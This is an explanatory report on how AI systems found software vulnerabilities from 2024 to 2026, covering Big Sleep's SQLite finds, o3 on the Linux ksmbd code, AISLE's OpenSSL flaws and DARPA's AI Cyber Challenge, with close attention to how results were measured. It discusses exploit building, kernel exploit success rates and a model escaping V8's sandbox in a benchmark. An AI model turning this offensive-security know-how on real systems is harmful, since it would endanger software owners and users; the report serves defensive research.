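# AI vulnerability discovery from 2024 to 2026: the milestones, how they were measured, and whether the pace can be extrapolated

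## What it means for AI to find a vulnerability, and how progress can be measured

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI systems, today almost always large language models, to find security flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a program do something its owner did not intend. Human researchers and older automatic tools have searched for such flaws for decades. Language models began finding them in 2024, when Google's agent Big Sleep found one in the database engine SQLite. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, found that by October 2025 agents could discover, prove and fix flaws in real software without human help. It also found that published claims about such systems are rarely comparable, which makes it hard to measure how fast the systems are improving.

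### What a vulnerability is

Suppose a program reserves 32 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user's name, and copies in whatever name arrives without checking its length. If the name has 200 letters, the program writes the surplus over the memory next to the buffer. Often it then crashes. But the neighbouring memory may also hold private data, or values that determine what the program does next, and in that case a stranger can influence the program's behaviour by choosing the surplus letters.

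This is a buffer overflow. It can corrupt or leak data, cause crashes, or allow unauthorised code to run, according to the *Secure by Design Alert* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA and the FBI call the defect "unforgivable" because effective ways to prevent it have long been available.

The repair for a vulnerability is often tiny, so most of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collected 920 historical flaws from 139 open-source projects. The median fix changed seven lines in one file, and the median codebase had about 613,000 lines.

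### Five different tasks

"AI found a vulnerability" can describe any of the first three tasks below, and news reports often use it loosely for the last two as well.

| Task | What the system starts with | What it has to deliver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing suspicious code | Source code | A report that some passage looks unsafe |
| Proving a flaw | Source code and a copy of the program to run | A proof of concept: an input that shows the flaw is real, usually by crashing the program |
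| Reproducing a known flaw | The same, plus a description of the flaw | An input that triggers that particular flaw |
| Building an exploit | A known flaw, often with its patch or a crashing input | A working attack that gives control over a system or its data |
| Attacking a network | A foothold on a network and an objective | A whole chain of steps that ends at the objective |

A suspicious passage is easy to report, but the report may be wrong. In the example above, an earlier part of the program may already refuse names longer than 30 letters, which would make the careless copy harmless. Maintainers of open-source software have had to read many wrong reports. According to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5% of the 2025 reports to curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet, held up, compared with 97% at the security library wolfSSL. The difficulty of finding a flaw also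 depends on how far somebody else has narrowed the search. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small models can recognise several of the well-known flaws that a much stronger model had found. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is much easier than finding it in 600,000 lines of code.

Proving a flaw and reproducing one both usually end in a crash, but a system reproducing a flaw starts with a description of it. When Shi and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 only a codebase and the means to build it, the model produced a crashing input in 24.9% of tasks and a crash plus a valid fix in 19.2%. When they supplied the crashing input and the crash log, it wrote a valid fix in 82.3%. Nearly all the failures without those hints therefore came at the discovery stage, since the model went on to a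 valid fix about three times in four once it had found a crash. Its fix also removed the flaw that the benchmark's builders had in mind in only 7.6% of tasks, because it had found others. A system can therefore be fairly good at finding *some* flaw in a program and poor at finding a given one, and a high score at reproducing described flaws doesn't show how well it searches without a description.

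The step from a crash to an exploit is larger. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is reachable, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Some flaws are of no further use to an attacker, and modern programs contain defences designed to stop an attacker who can cause a crash from taking control. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) divided exploitation into 16 separately checkable capabilities and tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They gave every model the patch that had fixed the flaw, so the models did not have to find it themselves. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but only one got past V8's sandbox (a barrier around the memory that a web page's code may touch),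 and only on one flaw.

An exploit, in turn, typically compromises one program on one machine. A whole attack may need many such steps in the right order, and the agent has to work out where it is, what it can reach from there and what to do when something fails. If an attack has 20 steps and an agent completes each with probability 0.8, without retrying, it finishes the attack with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. At 0.95 per step, the probability is 36%. A moderate improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden leap in completed attacks. (Real agents do retry, and real steps are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate how small changes per step add up.) An agent can also complete an attack on a network without discovering anything new, by using badly configured machines and long-known flaws.

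### How people found flaws before language models

Fuzzing automatically tests a program with huge numbers of varied inputs to see which make it fail. Testers usually pair it with a sanitizer, a tool that builds extra checks into the program so that it stops as soon as it accesses the wrong memory. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which fuzzes open-source projects continuously, had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025.

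Fuzzing's weakness is that its inputs are mostly guesses. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that went undetected through 16 years of fuzzing and human review. It appears only when a file splits one video frame into vastly more pieces than any normal video has, and randomly altering normal videos is very unlikely to produce such a file. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred programs and found that the number of additional flaws grew only with the logarithm of the number of machines. If finding one more flaw in a day takes twice as many machines, finding ten more takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. Doubling the machines does, however, find the same flaws in half the time.

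Static analysis tools inspect code without running it and flag patterns that tend to be dangerous. They can cover code that no test input reaches, but they raise many false alarms. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, consider precision a significant reason why fuzzing became much more widely used than static analysis, since a fuzzer delivers an input that demonstrably crashes the program. Human auditors read the code and understand what it is for, which neither kind of tool does, but they are slow and few. To get more people looking for flaws, companies offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report them. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit against a deployed version of V8, even when the flaw is already public.

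### What a language-model agent does differently

In this field, an agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow. The agent reads code as an auditor does and runs the program as a fuzzer does. In Naptime, the scaffold that Glazunov and Brand described in June 2024, the model could browse the code, write small scripts to construct inputs, and watch the program in a debugger. The model reads some code and forms a hypothesis, such as that nothing checks the length of a name before the program copies it. It then runs the program on an input that should cause a crash if the hypothesis is right. If nothing happens, the model inspects the program's state to find its mistake and tries again. If the program crashes, a separate component confirms the crash, so the result doesn't depend on the model's own claim.

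One set of tests shows how much this loop matters. Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 included small programs with planted buffer overflows, and a model had to answer at once, with no visible reasoning and no tools. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's paper. When Glazunov and Brand allowed it 20 separate answers under the same conditions and counted the best, it reached 0.20. With Naptime's tools, the same model scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 on the best of ten. But the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.21 with the same tools and 20 attempts, so a scaffold is no substitute for a capable model. Glazunov and Brand cautioned that puzzles like these always contain a bug and the way to reach it is always the same, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look.

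The procedure had changed little two years later. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, test its ideas and revise them. They ran many copies in parallel and assigned each a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy of the model then judged whether each report was real and interesting.

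Much of the public record concerns memory errors such as buffer overflows, because automatic confirmation works best for them. A sanitizer catches them mechanically, but it would not catch a flaw that lets one customer read another's invoices, because the program does not crash. Shi and colleagues restrict their benchmark to memory errors in C and C++ for this reason, and Carlini and colleagues name easy verification as one of their reasons for concentrating on these errors.

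### Five kinds of measurement

The cleanest way to measure discovery is to plant flaws in real programs, as DARPA, the US defence research agency, did in its AI Cyber Challenge. Because the organisers of such a competition know what they planted, they can calculate the share of flaws that each system found and, more unusually, the share it missed. However, planted flaws may not resemble the ones that programmers make by accident.

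A benchmark success rate is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes. The best-known example here is CyberGym, which has 1,507 historical flaws for models to reproduce. The success rate depends heavily on the budget. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 0.4% of the end-to-end tasks at $1 per task, 19.2% at $10 and 34.1% with no cap on cost. At $10 it trailed Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 22.6%, largely because Opus cost more per word and over half of its runs hit the limit. Lee and Brumley instead capped the number of turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool, so that prices would not affect the results. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. Epoch AI notes that this can happen well below 100% when some of the tasks are faulty.

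Time horizons avoid part of that problem. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. It can keep growing as long as someone can supply longer tasks with credible human times.

Counts of real flaws are the most convincing measure and the hardest to interpret. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so nobody can say what share a system missed. Lbath and colleagues therefore grade systems on precision, the share of their reports that turn out to be true. Counts also use different units. In late 2025, Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* listed 10 CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) for OpenAI's Aardvark, 72 accepted security fixes for Google DeepMind's CodeMender, and more than 70 entries in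 Big Sleep's own tracker. It would be a mistake to rank the three systems by those figures. Finally, counts rise with spending. When Anthropic gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the resulting spike in reported flaws came from a better model and how much from more searching.

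Evaluators use cyber ranges to measure the fifth task. A range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must carry out a complete multi-step attack. Evaluators record the average number of steps it completes, or how often it reaches the end. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs the most widely cited ranges.

### What a forecast would need

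Extrapolating means fitting a curve to past measurements and reading off a later point. It requires measurements of the same quantity, made in the same way, at enough dates, and some reason to expect the underlying process to continue. The record on AI and vulnerabilities is weak on all of these requirements.

Testers keep changing what they measure, often for good reasons. Since 2023, AISI has moved from questions in a chat window to capture-the-flag puzzles (exercises in which a solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden string) and then to simulated attacks with many steps, as it explains in a passage reprinted by OODA Loop. It changed tests because models outgrew the easier ones, but scores on the puzzles and the simulated attacks should not be plotted on the same curve. Changes in how a quantity is measured can also distort a trend. Anyone who plotted GPT-4 Turbo's scores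 of 0.05 and 1.00 by publication date would have seen a twentyfold rise within months, all of it due to tools and repeated attempts.

You can calculate a doubling time from any two measurements of a growing quantity. It is the number of months the quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. If the quantity goes from q₁ to q₂ in t months, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(q₂/q₁). A count that rises from 10 to 40 in a year has a doubling time of six months and would reach 160 a year later if the growth were exponential. A straight line through the same two points gives 70, and you need further measurements to tell which projection is better.

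A curve that fits many data points well can still predict poorly. Cheng and colleagues measured how much money Anthropic's models could take, in simulation, from 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. For recent models, the total doubled every 0.7 months and had reached $35 million. Twelve more months at that rate would multiply it about 145,000 times, to about $5 trillion from the same 12 contracts, even though the best model had already exploited all 12. Cheng and colleagues expect a plateau, but the fitted curve does not indicate where it will occur.

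The number of real flaws may also be limited, though nobody knows what the limit is. Lbath and colleagues review studies of vulnerability discovery by humans and fuzzers. One found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software, and another found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. If flaws do run out, the number found each year will fall even as the models that look for them improve.

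## First real vulnerabilities found by language models: SQLite, Linux and OpenSSL, 2024 to January 2026

At the start of 2024, the best public language model could often exploit a flaw when given a description of it, but could rarely find one unaided. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. One-day vulnerabilities are flaws that have been publicly described but that some systems have not yet patched. The researchers collected 15 of them from websites, Python packages and other open-source software, nearly all listed in the CVE catalogue, and rebuilt the vulnerable systems in isolation.

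The agent was 91 lines of code that connected a model to a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search. Given each flaw's CVE description, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one, so finding the flaws was the larger obstacle but not the only one. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised attacks on those. However, the agent may sometimes have found a published attack through web search and copied it.

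The 87% also depends on allowing five attempts, since a single attempt succeeded only 40% of the time. If every attempt on every flaw had a 40% chance, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), so the 40% and 87% figures reflect roughly the same ability. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, which Fang and colleagues divided by 0.4 to get $8.80 per working exploit. They estimated that a human expert would cost $25.

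Google's Naptime followed two months later. With its tools, GPT-4 Turbo got a perfect score on Meta's buffer-overflow puzzles. On a second group of puzzles, in which the model had to crash a small generated program, the top score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76, but details published by Glazunov and Brand show that much of this gain had little to do with the tools. They had compiled the programs with a sanitizer, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-answer score from 0.16 to 0.32. They then noticed that many of the puzzles had an unintended easy solution, because one helper function crashed on almost any unexpected character. With that shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo's best-of-20 score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

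On the corrected puzzles, tools raised the score for a single attempt from 0.26 to 0.32, and for the best of 20 attempts from 0.32 to 0.55. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining tools with repeated attempts. Small changes in the prompt could matter even more. Adding one sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash the program contained a vulnerability to exploit raised its score on the buffer-overflow puzzles from 0.26 to 0.72. Glazunov and Brand still thought these systems needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work.

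### Big Sleep and SQLite

By October 2024, Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. It had also found a real flaw in SQLite, which is built into many other programs. Google Project Zero (2024) announced the discovery in November.

The team used variant analysis, which means looking for problems similar to one that has already been fixed. Attackers do this routinely, because a programmer who makes a mistake in one place has often made it in another. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones by hand, then showed the agent a change with its description and asked it to look for related problems that remained in the current code. Project Zero considered this a better fit for the models of the time than an open-ended search, because it removed much of the ambiguity about where to begin.

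SQLite uses a number to record which column a search condition applies to, with −1 meaning the row's built-in identifier. A function in an extension that generates series of numbers did not handle −1 correctly. It used the number to calculate a position in a small array, and −1 produced a position before the array's start. In a normal release build, the program would then overwrite part of a neighbouring pointer (a stored memory address) and use the damaged pointer a moment later. Project Zero judged that an attacker could probably exploit this.

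The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the code change, guessed vaguely that SQLite might mishandle certain search conditions, and adapted a test that had come with the change. The test failed because it needed an extension that was not installed. The agent looked for a built-in substitute, picked the number-series extension, and crashed the program in a function only loosely related to the code change. It explained the flaw precisely only after the crash. The team had also helped by compiling SQLite with debugging checks that stopped the program as soon as the impossible position appeared. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

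A single short query triggers the crash, but years of fuzzing had missed it, mostly because nobody had fuzzed that code. OSS-Fuzz built SQLite without the extension, a second fuzzing set-up used an older version of the function that did not have the flaw, and a third, which would have covered it, was apparently little used. Project Zero then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the right build with sample inputs that contained the necessary keywords, and found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. That is only about six days on one processor core, and AFL is badly suited to database queries because most random changes to a query make it invalid. The team thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

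Google claimed only that this was the first time an AI agent had found an exploitable memory error in widely used software. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reported that Google acknowledged other AI tools had already found other kinds of flaw. A few months earlier, an AI system in DARPA's competition had found a milder flaw in SQLite, which is why Project Zero chose SQLite. Project Zero's post does not give the number of code changes the agent reviewed or the number of runs that found nothing.

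In July 2025 Google announced a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Its threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw but could not tell which one, a spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). Colleagues used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw from these "limited indicators". Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that a human would have had to pore over two versions of the source code. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, called it the first time, as far as Google knew, that an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. That may be right, but Google declined to describe the indicators, so readers cannot tell how much of the search was left for the agent.

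Three weeks later Google reported 20 flaws in open-source software. *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025) describes this as Big Sleep's initial public reporting. According to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*, Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and a human expert reviewed the findings before they went to the developers. Google at first withheld the technical details, as is usual, to give developers time to write patches.

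### o3 and the Linux kernel

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, which, unlike these announcements, included the model's failures. While auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, Heelan had found a use-after-free flaw by hand. In this kind of flaw, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. An attacker who controls what fills that memory in the meantime may be able to take over the program. Heelan tested whether OpenAI's o3 could find the same flaw without a scaffold or tools. He gave it about 3,300 lines of code and a short description of ksmbd, told it to look for use-after-free flaws, urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm, and repeated this 100 times.

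o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false alarms, though the published figures then add up to 102. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan read this as a twofold to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7. That may be right, but the sample is small. If o3 and Sonnet 3.7 were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 8 to 3 would still occur about one time in five.

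He then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands at once, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw once. Another of its reports described a use-after-free that Heelan had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. Finding it required working out that two connections can share one session, and that one can discard the user's data while the other is still reading it. From this report, Heelan also realised that his own proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate.

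Heelan gave the approximate length of the input, and Willison (2025) recorded o3's price at the time as $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the cost of a hit can be estimated.

| | Code for one command | Code for all commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input per run | 27,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Input cost per run | $0.27 | $1.00 |
| Runs that found the known flaw | 8 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
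| Input cost per hit | about $3.40 | $100 |
| The same after OpenAI's June 2025 price cut | about $0.70 | $20 |

These figures leave out the model's output, which cost four times as much per token as input and whose length Heelan did not give. Even so, the drop in the hit rate raised the cost of each hit more than the longer input did. Each run cost roughly four times as much, while each hit cost about thirty times as much.

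Checking the reports costs more than running the model. If a run costs c, produces r reports on average and finds the flaw with probability p, and checking one report costs t, then the average cost per find is (c + r × t) / p. Suppose a check takes half an hour at $50 an hour, the rate that Fang and colleagues assumed. In the smaller test, 8 hits and 28 false alarms in 100 runs give r = 0.36 and p = 0.08, so each find costs about $116, of which the model accounts for less than $4. For the larger test, Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, so checking would cost nearly $1,300 for each real flaw. A sensible reviewer would spend less by skipping repeated false alarms, which presumably occur when the model is run many times on the same code. On the other hand, Heelan's test code was known to contain a flaw. If only one piece of code in ten had a flaw that the model could find,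 each find would cost about ten times as much.

Luck also matters at hit rates this low. If a flaw turns up in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will all miss it. Someone repeating Heelan's larger experiment could easily have found nothing new and concluded that o3 was not capable of the task.

Heelan had narrowed the search considerably by choosing the code and the type of flaw, and o3 delivered a written argument with no crashing input. Reports without such an input are slow to check, which was still a problem for kernel developers in late 2026. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes ReproCue, an agent that tries to turn AI-written reviews of kernel code into inputs that crash the kernel. Its main measure of success counts only crashes that match the failure described in the review, since an unrelated crash would not confirm the report.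 ReproCue produced matching crashes for 49 reviews, and its developers sent the inputs to the kernel's mailing lists.

### AISLE and OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, the encryption library behind a large share of internet traffic, published 12 vulnerabilities, all found by the startup AISLE. Security researchers had examined OpenSSL closely for years, but *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (Fort, 2026) dates three of the flaws to between 1998 and 2000. AISLE began searching OpenSSL in August 2025. By late October it had found three of the four OpenSSL flaws that had received CVE numbers so far that year (Fort, 2025, *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*).

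OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the project's own list, rates one of the 12 flaws as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. The high-severity flaw is a textbook buffer overflow, triggered by an oversized value in an encrypted message. OpenSSL copied that value before verifying the message, so an attacker needed no valid key. The moderate flaw is also an overflow, but it is triggered by a type of file that programs seldom accept from untrusted sources. Many of the low-severity flaws can do no more than crash a program. Two others involve no crash. In one, a command-line tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file and reported success. In the other, an encryption routine could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted. A sanitizer would not have flagged either, so AISLE's system or its researchers must have noticed them some other way.

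Public accounts differ somewhat on what AISLE's system did and what people did. According to Fort, AISLE's founder, the system does everything from scanning the code to writing and testing a patch. People choose the targets and oversee and improve the system. For prominent projects, they also review the fixes and reports, though he says this "only rarely changes anything". In its technical post, AISLE credits an "autonomous analyzer" with finding all 12 vulnerabilities. In a press release, AISLE (2026) instead credits researchers who used "AI-driven discovery". OpenSSL's list names four AISLE researchers as the finders and no software, though that may just be convention. OpenSSL developers wrote seven of the 12 fixes without AISLE and shared the work on an eighth, and AISLE acknowledges that their knowledge of the code was essential for confirming the findings.

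The strongest point in AISLE's favour is that OpenSSL's own maintainers judged its findings. They have little time and good reason to turn down a doubtful report, and a CVE means that they accepted the flaw as a security problem. AISLE has also found flaws in other software. Fort's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* lists five CVEs in curl and more than 100 in over 30 other projects, including the Linux kernel and the major browsers. The day before the OpenSSL release, curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of its bug bounty because worthless AI-generated reports had overwhelmed his team. The quality of AI-generated reports to the same project can evidently vary greatly with how carefully the system is run. Fort wrote in the week that Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 flaws, and he argued that such totals matter less than how many of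 the flaws led to fixes in important software.

"Twelve out of twelve" is AISLE's share of the flaws that OpenSSL published that day, and it would have been lower if more people had been looking. (One other researcher did report one of the 12, 33 days after AISLE.) The share of all OpenSSL's flaws that the system can find is unknown, as Fort concedes. One commenter on his post suspected that OpenSSL's code is in worse condition than its importance would suggest, which would make the 12 flaws weaker evidence of the system's ability. A summary of a conference talk by AISLE's Krivka and Vlcek (2026), in *AI Found 12 Zero-Days In OpenSSL*, puts false positives below 5%, which would be far below Heelan's 50 to 1. But that is the company's own figure, and a filter strict enough to achieve it may also discard real flaws. AISLE's posts on OpenSSL do not name the underlying models or give the number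 of runs, their cost or how many reports the maintainers rejected, so nobody outside the company can calculate a cost per find.

### Possible and reliable

A confirmed find shows that a system of that kind, given that much help, can find a flaw like that one. By January 2026 this was beyond dispute for old and heavily tested software. How often the same system would succeed is a separate question, and a few later experiments show that a system able to find a flaw may do so only rarely.

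*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the same 25 Linux kernel exploits in five separate runs, with a proof of concept supplied each time. The model succeeded on 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of them, an average of 41%, and on 21 of the 25 (84%) at least once, so either percentage could truthfully be reported as its success rate. Both are almost exactly the same as GPT-4's in 2024, though GPT-5.4's targets were surely much harder.

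On 20 Windows tasks, the same agent averaged 24% per run. If its failures had been random, five runs would have solved about 15 of the tasks at least once, but they solved only 7. The agent was failing on mostly the same tasks, so more attempts would have helped little. Heelan's 8% looks like a case where more attempts do help, but a single published success isn't enough to tell. People also tend to publish what worked. Of the discoveries in SQLite, Linux and OpenSSL, only Heelan's was published with a count of the runs that missed.

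## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: the same competition in 2024 and 2025

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with the US health research agency ARPA-H to develop systems that find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Together, the competing systems found 37% of the flaws planted for the contest in the August 2024 semifinal and 86% in the final a year later. These two rounds are the closest thing in this field to the same test given twice, although much besides the AI models changed between them.

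### The rules

The organisers took real open-source projects and inserted flaws, most of them written by hand and modelled on old ones so that no language model could have seen the answers in training. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a finalist. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. These details come from *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the main academic study of the final. Several of its authors competed or helped to organise the contest.

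In the final, teams earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw and up to six for a correct patch. They could earn more by judging whether alerts from static analysis tools were valid and by grouping results that concerned the same flaw. Points for flaws and patches shrank by up to half as the deadline approached. To penalize incorrect submissions, the scorers multiplied a team's points by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A team that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points, and one that was wrong 60% of the time lost 13%. Theori, a security company, was ahead of Trail of Bits before the penalties but finished third because of them, which cost it $1.5 million.

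### The two rounds

DARPA (2024) reported that nearly 40 systems took part in the semifinal. They searched five projects: the Linux kernel, SQLite, the web server Nginx, the automation server Jenkins and the document parser Apache Tika. Together they found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Slides by the programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* give the total number of planted flaws as 59, so the systems found 37% and patched 25%.

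Seven teams advanced to the final, each with $2 million and a year to prepare. In the final, their systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, compared with two hours in the semifinal. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) also reported that the systems had analysed 54 million lines of code, at a cost of about $152 per competition task. The 24 projects that Zhang and colleagues list contain fewer than 10 million lines in total, so the 54 million presumably includes each project once for every challenge based on it. The network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million lines and seven challenges, would account for 34 million of those lines.

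In Carney's slides, $152 is the cost of one success, which can be a crashing input, a patch, a judgement on an alert or a grouping. The teams spent $359,000, which would mean about 2,360 successes at that rate. The tables of Zhang and colleagues, which exclude duplicates, show only about 430 accepted submissions, or more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one malfunctioning system submitted over 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. The cost per flaw is a more useful measure, and for Trail of Bits, which spent about $39,600 and found 28 flaws, it was roughly $1,400, including the work on patches but not the two years of development.

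### 86% or 77%

Many accounts say that the finalists found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. These figures also came from DARPA, and they are based on a total of 70 planted flaws, the number on Carney's slides when he announced the results in August 2025. DARPA later corrected the total on its web page to 63, and an editor's note says only that the competition's administrator settled on this number "upon further review". The numbers of flaws found and patched did not change.

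| | Of 70 planted flaws | Of 63 planted flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found: 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched: 43 | 61% | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the organisers' database, also count 63, so 86% and 68% are the figures to use. They report that the organisers excluded five challenges from the scoring because these lacked a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to the code. That might explain some of the seven missing flaws, but neither they nor DARPA says so. The corrected page wrongly describes 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified". That figure is the share of all 63. Teams patched 43 of the 54 they identified, or 80%.

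A more serious error is crediting the combined result to one system. A flaw counted as found if any of the seven systems found it, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that "one AI system" had identified 77% of the flaws and patched 61%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also credits one system with the 77%. Individual results can be calculated from Zhang and colleagues, who give each team's number of submissions and the share that were correct. For Trail of Bits, this gives 28 flaws found and 19 patched, the same numbers as in its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*.

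| Team | Final score | Flaws found | Flaws patched | Cloud computing | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $54,900 | $2,900 |
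| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,100 | $600 |

In the final, the best single system found 68% of the flaws and patched 49%, and the average system found 46%. The semifinal's 37% combines the results of nearly 40 systems, so the individual results were probably much lower. According to the AIxCC website, a team only had to find more than one flaw, in more than one class of vulnerability, to reach the final.

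### How much of it was AI

All seven finalists ran conventional fuzzers, and the table suggests that a system built mainly on fuzzing could find almost as many flaws as the winner. 42-b3yond-6ug's system found bugs mainly through fuzzing and program analysis, with language models in supporting roles such as writing initial test inputs. It found 41 flaws, two fewer than the winner, and spent $1,100 on models. It finished sixth largely because a bug in its software kept it from submitting most of its patches.

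To measure how much fuzzing contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, for up to six hours on each harness that could reach a planted flaw, and repeated this three times. It found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%), with 30 of the 40 in C projects but only 4 of the 23 in Java projects. Choosing the harnesses in advance made the fuzzer's task easier, but it still found a larger share of the final's flaws than all the semifinal systems together had found of the semifinal's. The organisers deliberately made some of the final's flaws easy to find. Their notes show that they meant the challenges in Wireshark and two other projects, which held 21 of the 63 flaws, mainly to test patching and the ability to tell similar flaws apart.

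The finalists did find 22 flaws that this fuzzer had missed, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to language models, because the teams had added few other improvements to their fuzzers. For 15 of the 22, the organisers had shown the systems a recent code change that contained the flaw, so a model could read the change and work out what input would trigger the flaw. Other flaws required inputs that random alteration almost never produces, such as a correctly compressed file or a path with certain characters encoded.

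One planted flaw appears only when a program reads a timestamp with 60 in its seconds field, as happens during a leap second. The program uses that value as an index into an array whose 60 entries are numbered 0 to 59, so it reads past the end. An earlier check rejects all such timestamps except certain real leap seconds. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes how a later version of one finalist's system detected that its inputs were not reaching the faulty code and tried historical leap seconds until one worked.

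Team Atlanta's winning system combined conventional techniques with language models. It contained three separate bug-finding systems, so that a failure in one would not stop the others. The one for C relied mostly on a heavily modified fuzzer and used language models to write and alter test inputs. Another, for all languages, used models much more, and some parts of it let them explore the code and construct crashing inputs by themselves. The team also put a lot of work into conventional program analysis and concluded that "AI alone isn't enough". Language models accounted for 28% of its spending during the final.

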